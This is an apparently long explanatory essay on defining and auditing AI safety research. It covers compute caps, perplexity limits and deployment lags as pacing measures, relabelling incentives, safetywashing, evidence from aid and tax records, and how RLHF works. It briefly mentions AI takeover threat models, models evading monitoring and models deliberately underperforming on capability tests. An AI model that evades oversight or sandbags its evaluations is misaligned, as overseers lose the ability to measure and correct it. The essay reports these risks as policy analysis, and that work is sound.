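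These figures are also hard to compare with the target Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024, that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Budgets include salaries, which probably make up more of the cost of safety research than of training large models, and "ethical use" could cover work that Anthropic leaves out of its 6% compute figure. Anthropic may therefore be closer to the target than that figure suggests, but these differences would have to be very large to account for the gap between 6% and a third.

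## Rules that would limit capabilities work and spare safety work

A loose definition of safety research misleads readers when a company reports how much compute it gives to that research, and when a rule limits capabilities research, it also lets the company continue work the rule was meant to stop. In 2026 several groups proposed such limits, which they called pacing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as intervening to delay when AIs of a given capability level are developed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

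Some versions of these rules hardly need to classify research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the option of a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute for inference (running finished models). An inspector would only have to distinguish inference from everything else, but safety researchers would have no compute for training experiments. IFP, a US think tank, proposes moving resources from specified research activities to other uses, such as inference and new applications, but only if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. That proposal requires a list of the specified activities.

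A rule that spares safety research needs a definition that works even when companies try to get around it. A company that has to cut its capabilities research can stop some of the work or relabel it as safety research, much as some firms have relabeled ordinary spending as research to qualify for tax breaks.

### Logging, classifying and auditing every job

The most detailed scheme, published by Larsen and Dean in November 2026, starts with a database of every job that runs on a company's chips. For a research job, the company would record the owner, chip type, time, code and datasets. The entry would also link to any jobs or AI agents the job started, and to any agent that started it. For a model answering questions, the company would record the model, how much text it handled and whether the results feed into training. It would also keep the transcript, unless it has an agreement with the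 user to store no data.

The company would then convert its chip-hours into a common unit and use both AI classifiers and people to sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. Anthropic likewise left mixed work out of its 6% figure for safety research. Capabilities work mainly consists of experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any use of models inside the company to help with these.

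An invented company shows what the rule might do to a compute budget:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The totals in the last row are slightly higher than the capabilities R&D figures because they include some customer use that feeds back into training. If a company trains on its customers' conversations, part of the compute that served those customers also helped improve its models.

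In this example, most of the compute that capabilities research loses goes to customers, whose share rises by 32 percentage points. Other R&D gains only 7 points. That category includes safety research but could also include other work that does little for capabilities, so the scheme allows more safety research without guaranteeing it.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

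The delay is limited partly because the cap is a percentage of the company's compute, which keeps growing. If that compute doubles every six months, then after about ten months 20% of it will equal 66% of the original total. The company would still progress more slowly than it would without the cap, but its capabilities researchers would soon have as much compute as they had before.

A public report, perhaps every two weeks, would give the overall allocation, explain the method, estimate the error rate and describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as non-capabilities. The company would draw the sample in proportion to compute, so a project with twice as much compute would be twice as likely to appear.

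A sample of 30 projects would probably reveal a large evasion. If projects accounting for 10% of the supposedly harmless compute were really capabilities research, the chance that at least one of them would appear in a given report is about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). If they accounted for 2%, the chance is about 45%, although it would rise over several reports. Readers would still have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's own description.

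A third-party auditor would therefore check the report. According to Lifland, the auditor has to establish that the company is using its visible compute as it claims and that no compute is hidden elsewhere. The second check must also cover other companies' chips. A company could use a rival's commercially available model for its own research, or let a model it had supposedly deployed for customers do research and then use the results internally.

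Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They argue that further auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under such pressure. If this means 6% of all compute, the error is small compared with the fall from 66% to 20%, but large compared with the cap. A company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allowed.

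A company could misreport its work without its leadership intending to. Staff who want to keep a project going may sincerely describe it in the most favourable way, and a small group could mislead the leadership. Larsen and Dean recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not using outside compute or misclassifying capabilities work to escape the limit. They would first include the report in the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires, and later move it to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect executives who could be punished for a false report to check their companies more carefully.

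### The definition of "capabilities activities"

Auditors can't check a classification unless they know what belongs in each class, and Larsen and Dean admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield try to supply one. Their definition of "capabilities activities" has three requirements:

1. Substantially restricting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
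2. This should remain true if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
3. Reasonable experts should largely agree on how the definition classifies an activity, even if they disagree about how much the activity helps capabilities.

The third requirement is the most useful departure from the effect test. Experts may never agree on how much a particular interpretability project will speed up AI, but they might agree on whether it involved training a new model, and a rule could rely on that.

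A very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, meets all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and keep serving outsiders, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. The activities they would exempt include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest dropping either or both exemptions if these categories prove too hard to judge. Dropping the safety exemption would make the rule easier to enforce, but safety research would then compete with capabilities research for the same capped compute.

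They prefer false positives because of the second requirement. If the definition wrongly counts a harmless project as capabilities research, the company loses that project or has to fit it under the cap. If the definition wrongly exempts a useful kind of capabilities research, every company can move more compute into that research, so the error grows.

Westover and Sheffield also think it doesn't matter how the definition treats activities that need very little compute, which avoids many arguments about theory and small experiments. A small experiment can still produce an algorithm that lets later models be trained with much less compute. A compute cap offers some protection even then, because the company has to test the algorithm on larger models before relying on it, and those tests would count toward the cap.

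### Preference training, interpretability and a hacking test

Three ordinary jobs show where these principles give clear answers.

The any-positive-effect rule counts training a new model on people's preferences, as in RLHF, as capabilities work, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that are more useful and more often correct. The second requirement also weighs against exempting preference training, since a company could ask its raters to reward working code and correct proofs, then describe a programme to improve coding and mathematics as safety training. The case for exempting much narrower training, such as teaching an existing model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, is stronger. An auditor would have to look at the training data to tell the two apart.

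Interpretability is harder to classify because Larsen and Dean describe the threshold in several ways. They first say that "any" positive effect on capabilities is enough. They then define non-capabilities R&D as work with "minimal" capability externalities, and say that the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can use exempt compute for work with large ones. If a team looks inside a finished model for signs that it is lying, its work might someday help another team build a better model. That makes it capabilities research on the strictest reading, though it would normally be exempt on the looser ones.

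A company that reports every two weeks also has to classify an interpretability job long before anyone knows how people will use the result. It would have to go by the code, the data and the stated plan, which is closer to a test of method than of effect. Many such studies would use too little compute for their classification to matter. But a project that trained a large new model with a more transparent design would use enough, and a rule designed to err toward false positives should count it because it would produce a new and possibly more capable model.

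The last job is a test of whether a model can break into computer systems. Larsen and Dean treat evaluations as a form of internal inference, which they divide into capabilities and safety. If a company runs the test once on a finished model to decide whether to release it, the test naturally counts as safety. If it runs the same test on twenty experimental models to find the best training recipe, the test is part of an experiment to improve algorithms. If it rewards a model for succeeding at the test, the test has become training material. The log would help distinguish these uses, since it records whether the results of an inference job feed into training, but it would help less if a researcher read the scores and changed the recipe by hand.

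In all three examples, a single field of research includes jobs that a regulator would want to treat differently. A list of exempt fields would therefore be easy to abuse, and a rule applied to individual jobs would require auditors to see a great deal of confidential material.

### What strict counting costs safety research

The main objection to the strict rule is that it could sharply reduce mixed research, which improves both safety and capabilities. Imagine a company that uses 60 units of compute for pure capabilities research and 6 for mixed research, and must cut the total to 20. If it cuts both in proportion, mixed research falls to about 1.8 units. A company that mainly wants a better product may cut mixed research further to leave more compute for its most profitable work. Amodei's claim that current models are a "gold mine" for alignment researchers makes this more worrying, because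 studying those models closely may well reveal ways to improve them.

Defenders can reply that the rule doesn't forbid mixed work, since the company can give it all 20 units. A strict rule also rewards researchers for finding safety methods that have little effect on capabilities, as Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted. And if mixed work were exempt, the company could describe much of its capabilities research as mixed. These replies are persuasive to someone who thinks slowing capabilities is the urgent task, but less so to someone who thinks the most valuable safety research can't be separated from capabilities work. On the second view, the cap would delay safety methods along with the models that need them.

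The economist Li Gan approaches the trade-off with a mathematical model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Its reference company, as described earlier, gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Capability advances at the rate

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

where K is the company's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ represents how good its current model is at doing research. With ε at one half, as in Gan's scenario, halving the research share reduces the pace to about 71% of what it was. By the same formula, Larsen and Dean's cut from 66% to 20% would reduce the pace to about 55%, a much smaller fall than the cut in compute suggests.

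In the model, a regulator wants to minimise the chance of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Extra compute for safety research can come from customers, who then lose services while capability advances still arrive on schedule. It can also come from capability research, which delays those advances and brings the benefits and drawbacks described earlier. The regulator must keep the loss of customer services within a set limit and may not delay any advance by more than 12 months.

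In the main scenario, taking the compute from customers and spending more of it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research. This is in tension with Larsen and Dean's example, in which customers receive most of the freed compute.

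However, this result depends on the company's current allocation. Gan finds that capability research becomes the cheaper source once its share passes about 64%, and argues from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that the company has passed this point. The accounts do not clearly show this, because the share for everything except paying customers could be as low as 62%, as noted earlier, and it covers more than capability research. The model also barely covers what governments might do with extra time, which is the main reason Larsen and Dean want it. Its probabilities come from assumptions about risk, so they are useful for comparing policies within the scenario, not as forecasts.

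Gan considers a regulator who must fix the split between safety and capabilities work before knowing how effective safety research will be. Among the rules tested, committing early has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities. That spillover changes how large a given rule's downside is, and therefore which allocations the regulator can accept.

Classification errors matter more once a rule has made safety research large. Suppose we extend the formula so that a fifth of safety compute adds as much to capability as the same amount of compute in capability research. At the reference shares of 50% for capability research and 5% for safety, the company effectively has 51% of its compute in capability research, and progress is only 1% faster than planned. If a regulator then moves 20 points from capability research to safety, the shares become 30% and 25%. The company effectively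 has 35% in capability research, and progress is about 8% faster than the regulator planned. This is an argument for strict counting, or at least for measuring the side effects of the largest safety projects.

### Limiting the models instead of the research

If research is so hard to classify, a rule could instead limit the models it produces. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes a measure for doing this. Pachocki argues that most of the methods in a modern AI system only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict an enormous amount of text, so the industry should track how well its models predict text.

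Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a probability of one in two would have a perplexity of 2. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. Pachocki would like developers to agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

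Under a cap on perplexity, nobody has to decide whether an interpretability project is really capabilities research. Safety researchers can use as much compute as their employer will give them, as long as the company does not train a model beyond the cap. The cap also still works when algorithms improve, whereas a cap on compute lets a company that finds a more efficient method train a stronger model with the same number of chips.

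Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, 2026, publishing the company's own loss curve and welcoming shared measures, but listing three drawbacks. The most serious is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns in its second stage of training, reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Kaplan compared several OpenAI models on a general capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against o3's 149, so a tightening limit would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, though their scores differed by 22 points.

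OpenAI's record makes the gap look larger still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-5.2 would have allowed nearly all of the progress users saw in that time. It would have more effect now, because pretraining has improved greatly starting with GPT-5.3. The older figures may not be comparable with the newer ones, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into the units its models predict, and the published graph may not correct for this.

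In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of the gap using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if a cap left reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

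The other two drawbacks Kaplan identifies concern how companies would respond. They could evade the limit by changing their training methods in ways that make the loss worse without making the model weaker. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

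Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a limit on perplexity could be evaded. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give no probability to words that contain a Z. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, and there may be no clear line between evasion and an unusual training method. They still think the limit would do good, though less than other ways of pacing.

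Their larger worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods that they couldn't use under the limit. Someone could steal the unused discoveries, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit was relaxed. Compute caps have a similar weakness, since a company can move its chips back to capabilities research. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a perplexity limit paired with a restriction on research into better pretraining methods, but someone would again have to decide which research the restriction covers.

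Regulators would face the same difficulty if they tried to cover reinforcement learning, which improves both capability and safety. A limit on how much of it a company may do would restrict both. If the limit exempted safety training, auditors would have to decide whether each run of preference training qualified. Testing the finished model for capability, as Kaplan suggests, avoids that decision, but developers would have to agree on the tests and prevent models from deliberately doing badly on them.

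Another kind of rule restricts which models may do research. Under a "deployment lag" of six months, for example, a company could use a model for AI R&D only if it was at least six months old or no more capable than the company's models of six months ago. Under a "freeze", the company could not use any model above a fixed level of capability. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges compute caps to be about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. It says using both would be ideal, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

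A lag that applies to both safety and capabilities research does not need to distinguish between them, but it also denies safety researchers the newest models, which are said to be much more helpful for experimental alignment work. If safety researchers get an exemption, the company has a reason to describe its capabilities experiments as safety research. Any lag also requires an auditor to know which internal jobs are AI R&D and which model is doing them. For this reason, Lifland argues that nearly every form of pacing depends on audited compute disclosure, even if the rule never mentions compute. Otherwise, a company could obey the rule on the chips that inspectors can see and break it on others.

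### Prohibitions in a draft treaty and a US bill

The proposals so far mostly slow research or move resources away from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went further in November 2025 with a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in a training run and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. It would also forbid research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The draft is meant to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe.

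The two restrictions support each other. A treaty that restricted only the size of training runs would weaken over time as algorithms improved. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result every year, then after three years a training run at the limit could achieve what would originally have required eight times as much computation.

The part about verification would forbid some research that other definitions might exempt, because it judges research by its effect on enforcement, not by the researcher's purpose or the effect on the model. For example, a method for training a model across many small, scattered groups of chips doesn't necessarily make the model more capable, but it could help a country hide a large training run from inspectors. The method would be forbidden even if someone developed it to let hospitals train a model together without sharing patients'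 records.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, is aimed more at systems. The magazine *Reason* reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. A ban on a kind of system applies regardless of intent, so it would cover a team that wanted to build a forbidden system to study its dangers as well as one that wanted to sell it.

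Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would restrict less AI development, but it would have to define the kind of research it prohibits. If an AI agent runs a thousand experiments to find a training method that makes models more honest, and the best method also makes them better at science, a court would need to decide whether the agent was doing safety research or building a better AI.

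## Incentives to relabel work

An AI company that reports using a larger share of its compute for safety research than before may have deceptively renamed a coding project that its managers know has little to do with safety. It may have reclassified preference training as safety research in good faith, though others could honestly disagree because the category is fuzzy. Or it may have responded to a reward for safety work by giving its safety teams more chips. The company is doing more safety research only in the last case, but outsiders who see only the percentage can't tell the three cases apart.

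In practice, there is no sharp line between deception and disagreement. Researchers whose employer profits from better models may sincerely come to believe that safety requires better models. Self-interest would favour Anthropic's argument that it must build frontier models in order to study them, but an honest researcher would also make that argument if it were true.

### Who gains, and the word "safetywashing"

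A grant applicant with a borderline project gets the whole grant or nothing, depending on whether reviewers accept it as safety research. A company whose work is accepted as safety research gains recruits and goodwill, and may gain permission to continue developing its models. Some proposals would require a developer to present outside auditors with a "safety case", an argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Because companies would be under strong pressure to keep going, Westover expects "a sort of safetywashing or regulatory capture", in which they carry on as before with a stamp of approval.

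The word "safetywashing" became common after Adam Scholl's forum post *Safetywashing* (2022), which modelled it on greenwashing. Scholl's examples of greenwashing include a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that the oil company Chevron reportedly spends little to maintain but features in advertisements costing many millions. Another is the hotel sign asking guests to reuse their towels, which saves the hotel money but probably also helps the environment a little. Scholl predicted that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would misleadingly present their projects as helpful to it. Scholl may have popularised the term rather than invented it, since at least one commenter remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

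Scholl's AI example was a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the company's reasoning, the work would collect feedback about what people want. Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but had not spoken to anyone there and admitted to possibly missing something. So even the original example could have been an honest disagreement.

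Some people gain only the feeling of being useful. Another commenter left a well-paid job for a traineeship in AI policy at the European Parliament. They later concluded that they had been looking for work that resembled a contribution to AI safety, with only a weak idea of how it would make AI safer.

Critics of the term "safetywashing" point out that anyone can measure an oil company's emissions, whereas researchers disagree about what would make AI safe. An accusation of safetywashing may therefore mean only that the accuser prefers a different approach. For example, a researcher might find the arguments about human extinction weak and work on errors in medical AI instead. That is safety research by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but someone worried mainly about extinction might still call it safetywashing.

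Hendrycks, replying to Scholl, said this problem was why his team had introduced "X-Risk Sheets", a questionnaire for papers that claim to reduce existential risk. Researchers must explain how their work would help and give evidence that they are not just advancing capabilities. One critic expected researchers to treat the form as a formality, and pointed to a completed sheet for a paper on using AI to forecast world events. The researchers had argued in it that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI creates. The critic had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting questions about AI, and had stopped because the work did not seem to matter for alignment. A defender replied that without the sheet, the researchers could have made the same claim privately to funders, in vaguer terms, and nobody could have disputed it. That seems right, but it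 only shows that the sheet can expose disagreements, not that it can detect dishonesty.

### Safety work under other names

The incentive reverses where the word "safety" is a handicap. A team that wants compute to stop a model inventing facts may get it sooner by promising its managers fewer customer complaints and calling the project reliability or performance work. Work on detecting misbehaving AI agents could be labelled security. This relabelling makes the safety field look smaller than it is, and a count based on team names would miss the relabelled work.

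Governments have done something similar. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that the institute's work "won't change". But it also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

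The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start, which would make the new name more accurate than the old one. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that others were worried by the change, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the new remit in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias, while the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. It would test models wherever they came from. Kyle added that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government must not ignore this.

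That last point keeps alignment within the institute's remit, though its name suggests otherwise. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as withstanding deliberate attacks on an AI system. By these definitions, a model that pursues the wrong aims without an attacker's involvement is a safety problem. The institute nevertheless launched the Alignment Project under its new name. "Security" in that name evidently means national security and protection from crime, a different and in some ways broader idea.

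The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The center stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology and would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The statement also gave it work on behalf of American industry, including assessing international competition in AI and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a supportive statement from an advocacy group, nevertheless described the change as continuing the institute's "core mission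 under a new name".

The center has since changed its name again. It was still CAISI in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By late October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Risk testing continued in some form. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a new test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

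Other changes at the center may matter more than its renaming. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Both headlines still call it a center for AI safety, more than a year after the government dropped "safety" from its name.

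In both countries, the new name partly relabelled existing work and partly reflected a real change of remit. Anyone counting government safety institutes by name would have recorded two closures in 2025, although both bodies remained open.

### Mislabelled projects in climate aid

There is very little direct evidence of how common relabelling is in AI. Ren and colleagues tested what safety benchmarks measure, not how people describe their work. Researchers have had independent coders reclassify a sample of foreign aid projects and published the error rate, but nobody appears to have done the same for projects labelled as safety research.

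Donor countries report their aid projects to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, using tags called Rio markers. A project scores 2 if tackling climate change is its principal objective, meaning the donor would not have funded it otherwise. It scores 1 if climate is a significant objective among others, and 0 if climate is not an objective. Donors score their own projects, and OECD staff check the scores in depth only occasionally.

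The OECD designed the markers to describe how far environmental concerns had entered aid policy. Most rich countries then began using them to report whether they were keeping their financial promises to poorer ones, including a pledge to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, so the markers became evidence in an international dispute about money.

*Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2010) examined 636,962 aid projects from 21 donors between 1995 and 2008. It searched the project descriptions for keywords, removed irrelevant matches by hand, and rechecked projects that donors had tagged but the search had not found. *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) was based on reading the title and description of every project that donors had tagged for 2012 as helping countries adapt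 to climate change.

| | Michaelowa and Michaelowa | Weikmans and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Projects with a climate tag | 10,414 | 5,200 |
| Tag confirmed | 4,321 (41%) | 1,317 (25%) |
| No clear link to the tagged aim | 3,226 (31%) | 3,444 (66%) |
| Too little information | 2,867 (28%) | 439 (8%) |

The two columns use different criteria, so they do not show that reporting got worse. Michaelowa and Michaelowa accepted any link to cutting emissions or adapting to the effects of climate change. Weikmans and colleagues looked only for adaptation and required the description to mention it clearly. They found that only $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion in aid tagged for adaptation appeared genuine.

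Some of the mistakes are hard to explain as deliberate mislabeling. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found climate tags on a study of elephant calls, a festival of films about love, and a Belgian project concerning the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Donors also failed to tag 3,254 projects that were relevant to cutting emissions, which a government trying to look greener would be unlikely to do on purpose.

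The two researchers then tested whether politics also played a part, reasoning that purely careless errors should not depend on who was in parliament. They compared donors over time, controlling for what the projects actually did. When green parties' share of parliamentary seats rose by one percentage point, the share of projects with a climate tag rose by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly a sixteenth of the overall tagged share of 1.6%. Left-wing governments tagged somewhat fewer projects than right-wing ones, perhaps because they were readier to act on climate and had less need to exaggerate. The models explained at most about 15% of the variation, so they support a political influence but don't show that it was the main cause.

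Weikmans and colleagues found more signs of confusion. Of the projects they rejected, apparently 56% served some other environmental purpose and 14% aimed to cut emissions, while about 28% had no connection with climate or the environment. But critics had been reporting such errors for years, and donors under pressure to show action on climate had little reason to fix them. Canada was the only country in the study that over-tagged half or less of its projects.

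The study's coders went through the projects only once and saw only public descriptions, which were often short. Officials may have known of a genuine climate component that the description left out. Weikmans and colleagues answer that the rules require the documents to state the objective explicitly, and that some officials who tag projects know no more than the coders did.

A correct tag can also overstate how much money goes to the tagged purpose. If a donor builds a $100 million road and spends $5 million of that on flood protection, the marker system counts the full $100 million under the tag. Some countries scale such figures down before reporting them, but they use different percentages. AI companies would also have to choose how much to count for projects that advance both safety and capabilities.

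### Relabelled expenses in Chinese company accounts

Tax records allow a more precise test because the reward is a known sum of money. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme that taxes qualifying high-tech firms at 15% instead of the standard 25%. To qualify from 2008, small firms had to spend at least 6% of their sales on R&D, medium firms 4% and large firms 3%.

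A large firm with sales of 1,000 million yuan, profits of 100 million and an R&D budget of 28 million would be 2 million short of the threshold. If it reported another 2 million of R&D and met the programme's other conditions, its tax bill would fall from about 25 million yuan to 15 million. It could reach the threshold by doing more research or by describing 2 million yuan of office costs as research.

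Chen and colleagues studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms' reported research spending clustered just above the threshold at which firms of their size qualified for a tax break, and not at the thresholds for other sizes, so the tax break was almost certainly the reason. The clustering alone does not show relabelling, since the firms could have done the extra research they reported.

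Chinese firms report R&D under administrative expenses, alongside items such as office salaries and travel. The evidence for relabelling is that the other administrative expenses drop suddenly at each threshold. For large firms, the drop equals 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no similar drop in other costs or in reported sales. Firms also could not easily invent purchases, because the tax authority holds invoices from the companies they trade with.

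The researchers then built a model of how firms choose between real and relabelled research, and fitted it to the data for large firms. In the model, relabelling accounts for 24.2% of reported R&D on average, with a share of 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3% for one at the ninetieth. The programme also led the median participating firm to increase its true R&D by 16.4%, so a firm could relabel spending and do more real research in the same year.

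Chen and colleagues acknowledge innocent explanations for part of the drop. Firms may have started recording research they had previously overlooked, or moved money from administration into research. When the researchers assumed that such changes accounted for a quarter of the drop, their other estimates barely changed.

Relabelling increased with the size of the reward. In simulations with a 6% threshold, cutting the preferential tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share of R&D by almost ten percentage points. Larger tax cuts attracted firms that had fewer good research projects and so had more reason to fake research.

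A sharp threshold can still be the better policy. An ordinary tax credit for all R&D would avoid the jump in reward, but tax officials would have to spread their checks over many more firms. If firms relabelled as much under the credit as they did under the threshold, the government would pay more for the same increase in real research. The credit would cost less only if relabelling fell below about 14% of reported R&D.

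### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several of the same conditions would exist under a limit on capabilities research. A company slightly above the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean consider could comply by reclassifying a few jobs, much as the imaginary firm could reclassify its office costs. The temptation is weaker when a company publishes a figure but doesn't have to meet a set level. Anthropic left mixed work out of its 6%, which made the figure smaller.

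The Chinese results also suggest where to look for misreporting. Firms relabelled expenses whose purpose was hard to verify, but not figures that their trading partners could contradict. The purpose of an AI company's compute is also harder to check than the amount. An auditor could look for the equivalent of the drop in administrative expenses, which would be a rise in safety compute just before a reporting date and an equal fall in compute for product research. If the staff, code and datasets stay the same, the company has probably changed only the label.

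Such a test would be less conclusive for AI. Chen and colleagues could see firms cluster at a threshold because they had data on hundreds of thousands of firms, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. An auditor would need detailed records from inside each company, as noted in the proposals for audited compute reports.

A bigger obstacle is that safety research has no agreed definition. People who recoded aid projects could use a written rule, even if donors had misunderstood it. Suppose coders reviewed 100 AI projects labelled as safety research and found that 90 aimed to reduce harm, but only 50 improved safety without a noticeable gain in capability. The error rate would be 10% if they sorted by intent and 50% if they sorted by effect. A headline about safetywashing could cite either figure, though the 40 projects that account for the difference might all have been labelled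 honestly.

An AI company may want a project to count as safety when it reports to a regulator and as product improvement when it reports to investors. The Chinese firms gained only by reporting more research, so their errors had a predictable direction. The error rates from aid and tax records are therefore a poor guide to mislabeling in AI, where even the direction of the error may depend on who reads the report.

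## Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a disputed case

Critics of RLHF mostly accept that its developers were aiming at safety, but argue that the work did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Paul Christiano, one of the developers, was writing about the approach as a route to alignment in 2015, long before it had any commercial value.

### How the method works

Reinforcement learning works well when a programmer can write down exactly what deserves a reward, as in a video game that keeps score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks for which nobody can write such a rule, like scrambling an egg. A person can still tell which of two attempts is better, but a system may need thousands of hours of practice, too much for anyone to watch. The team therefore trained a second network to predict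 people's judgments and used its predictions as the reward.

Applied to a language model, the method has three steps:

1. People compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

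The second step needs a formula that turns scores into predicted preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, and the prediction depends only on the gap between them. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that half of raters will choose A. If A is one point ahead, it predicts 73%, and if A is two points ahead, it predicts 88%. In much the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

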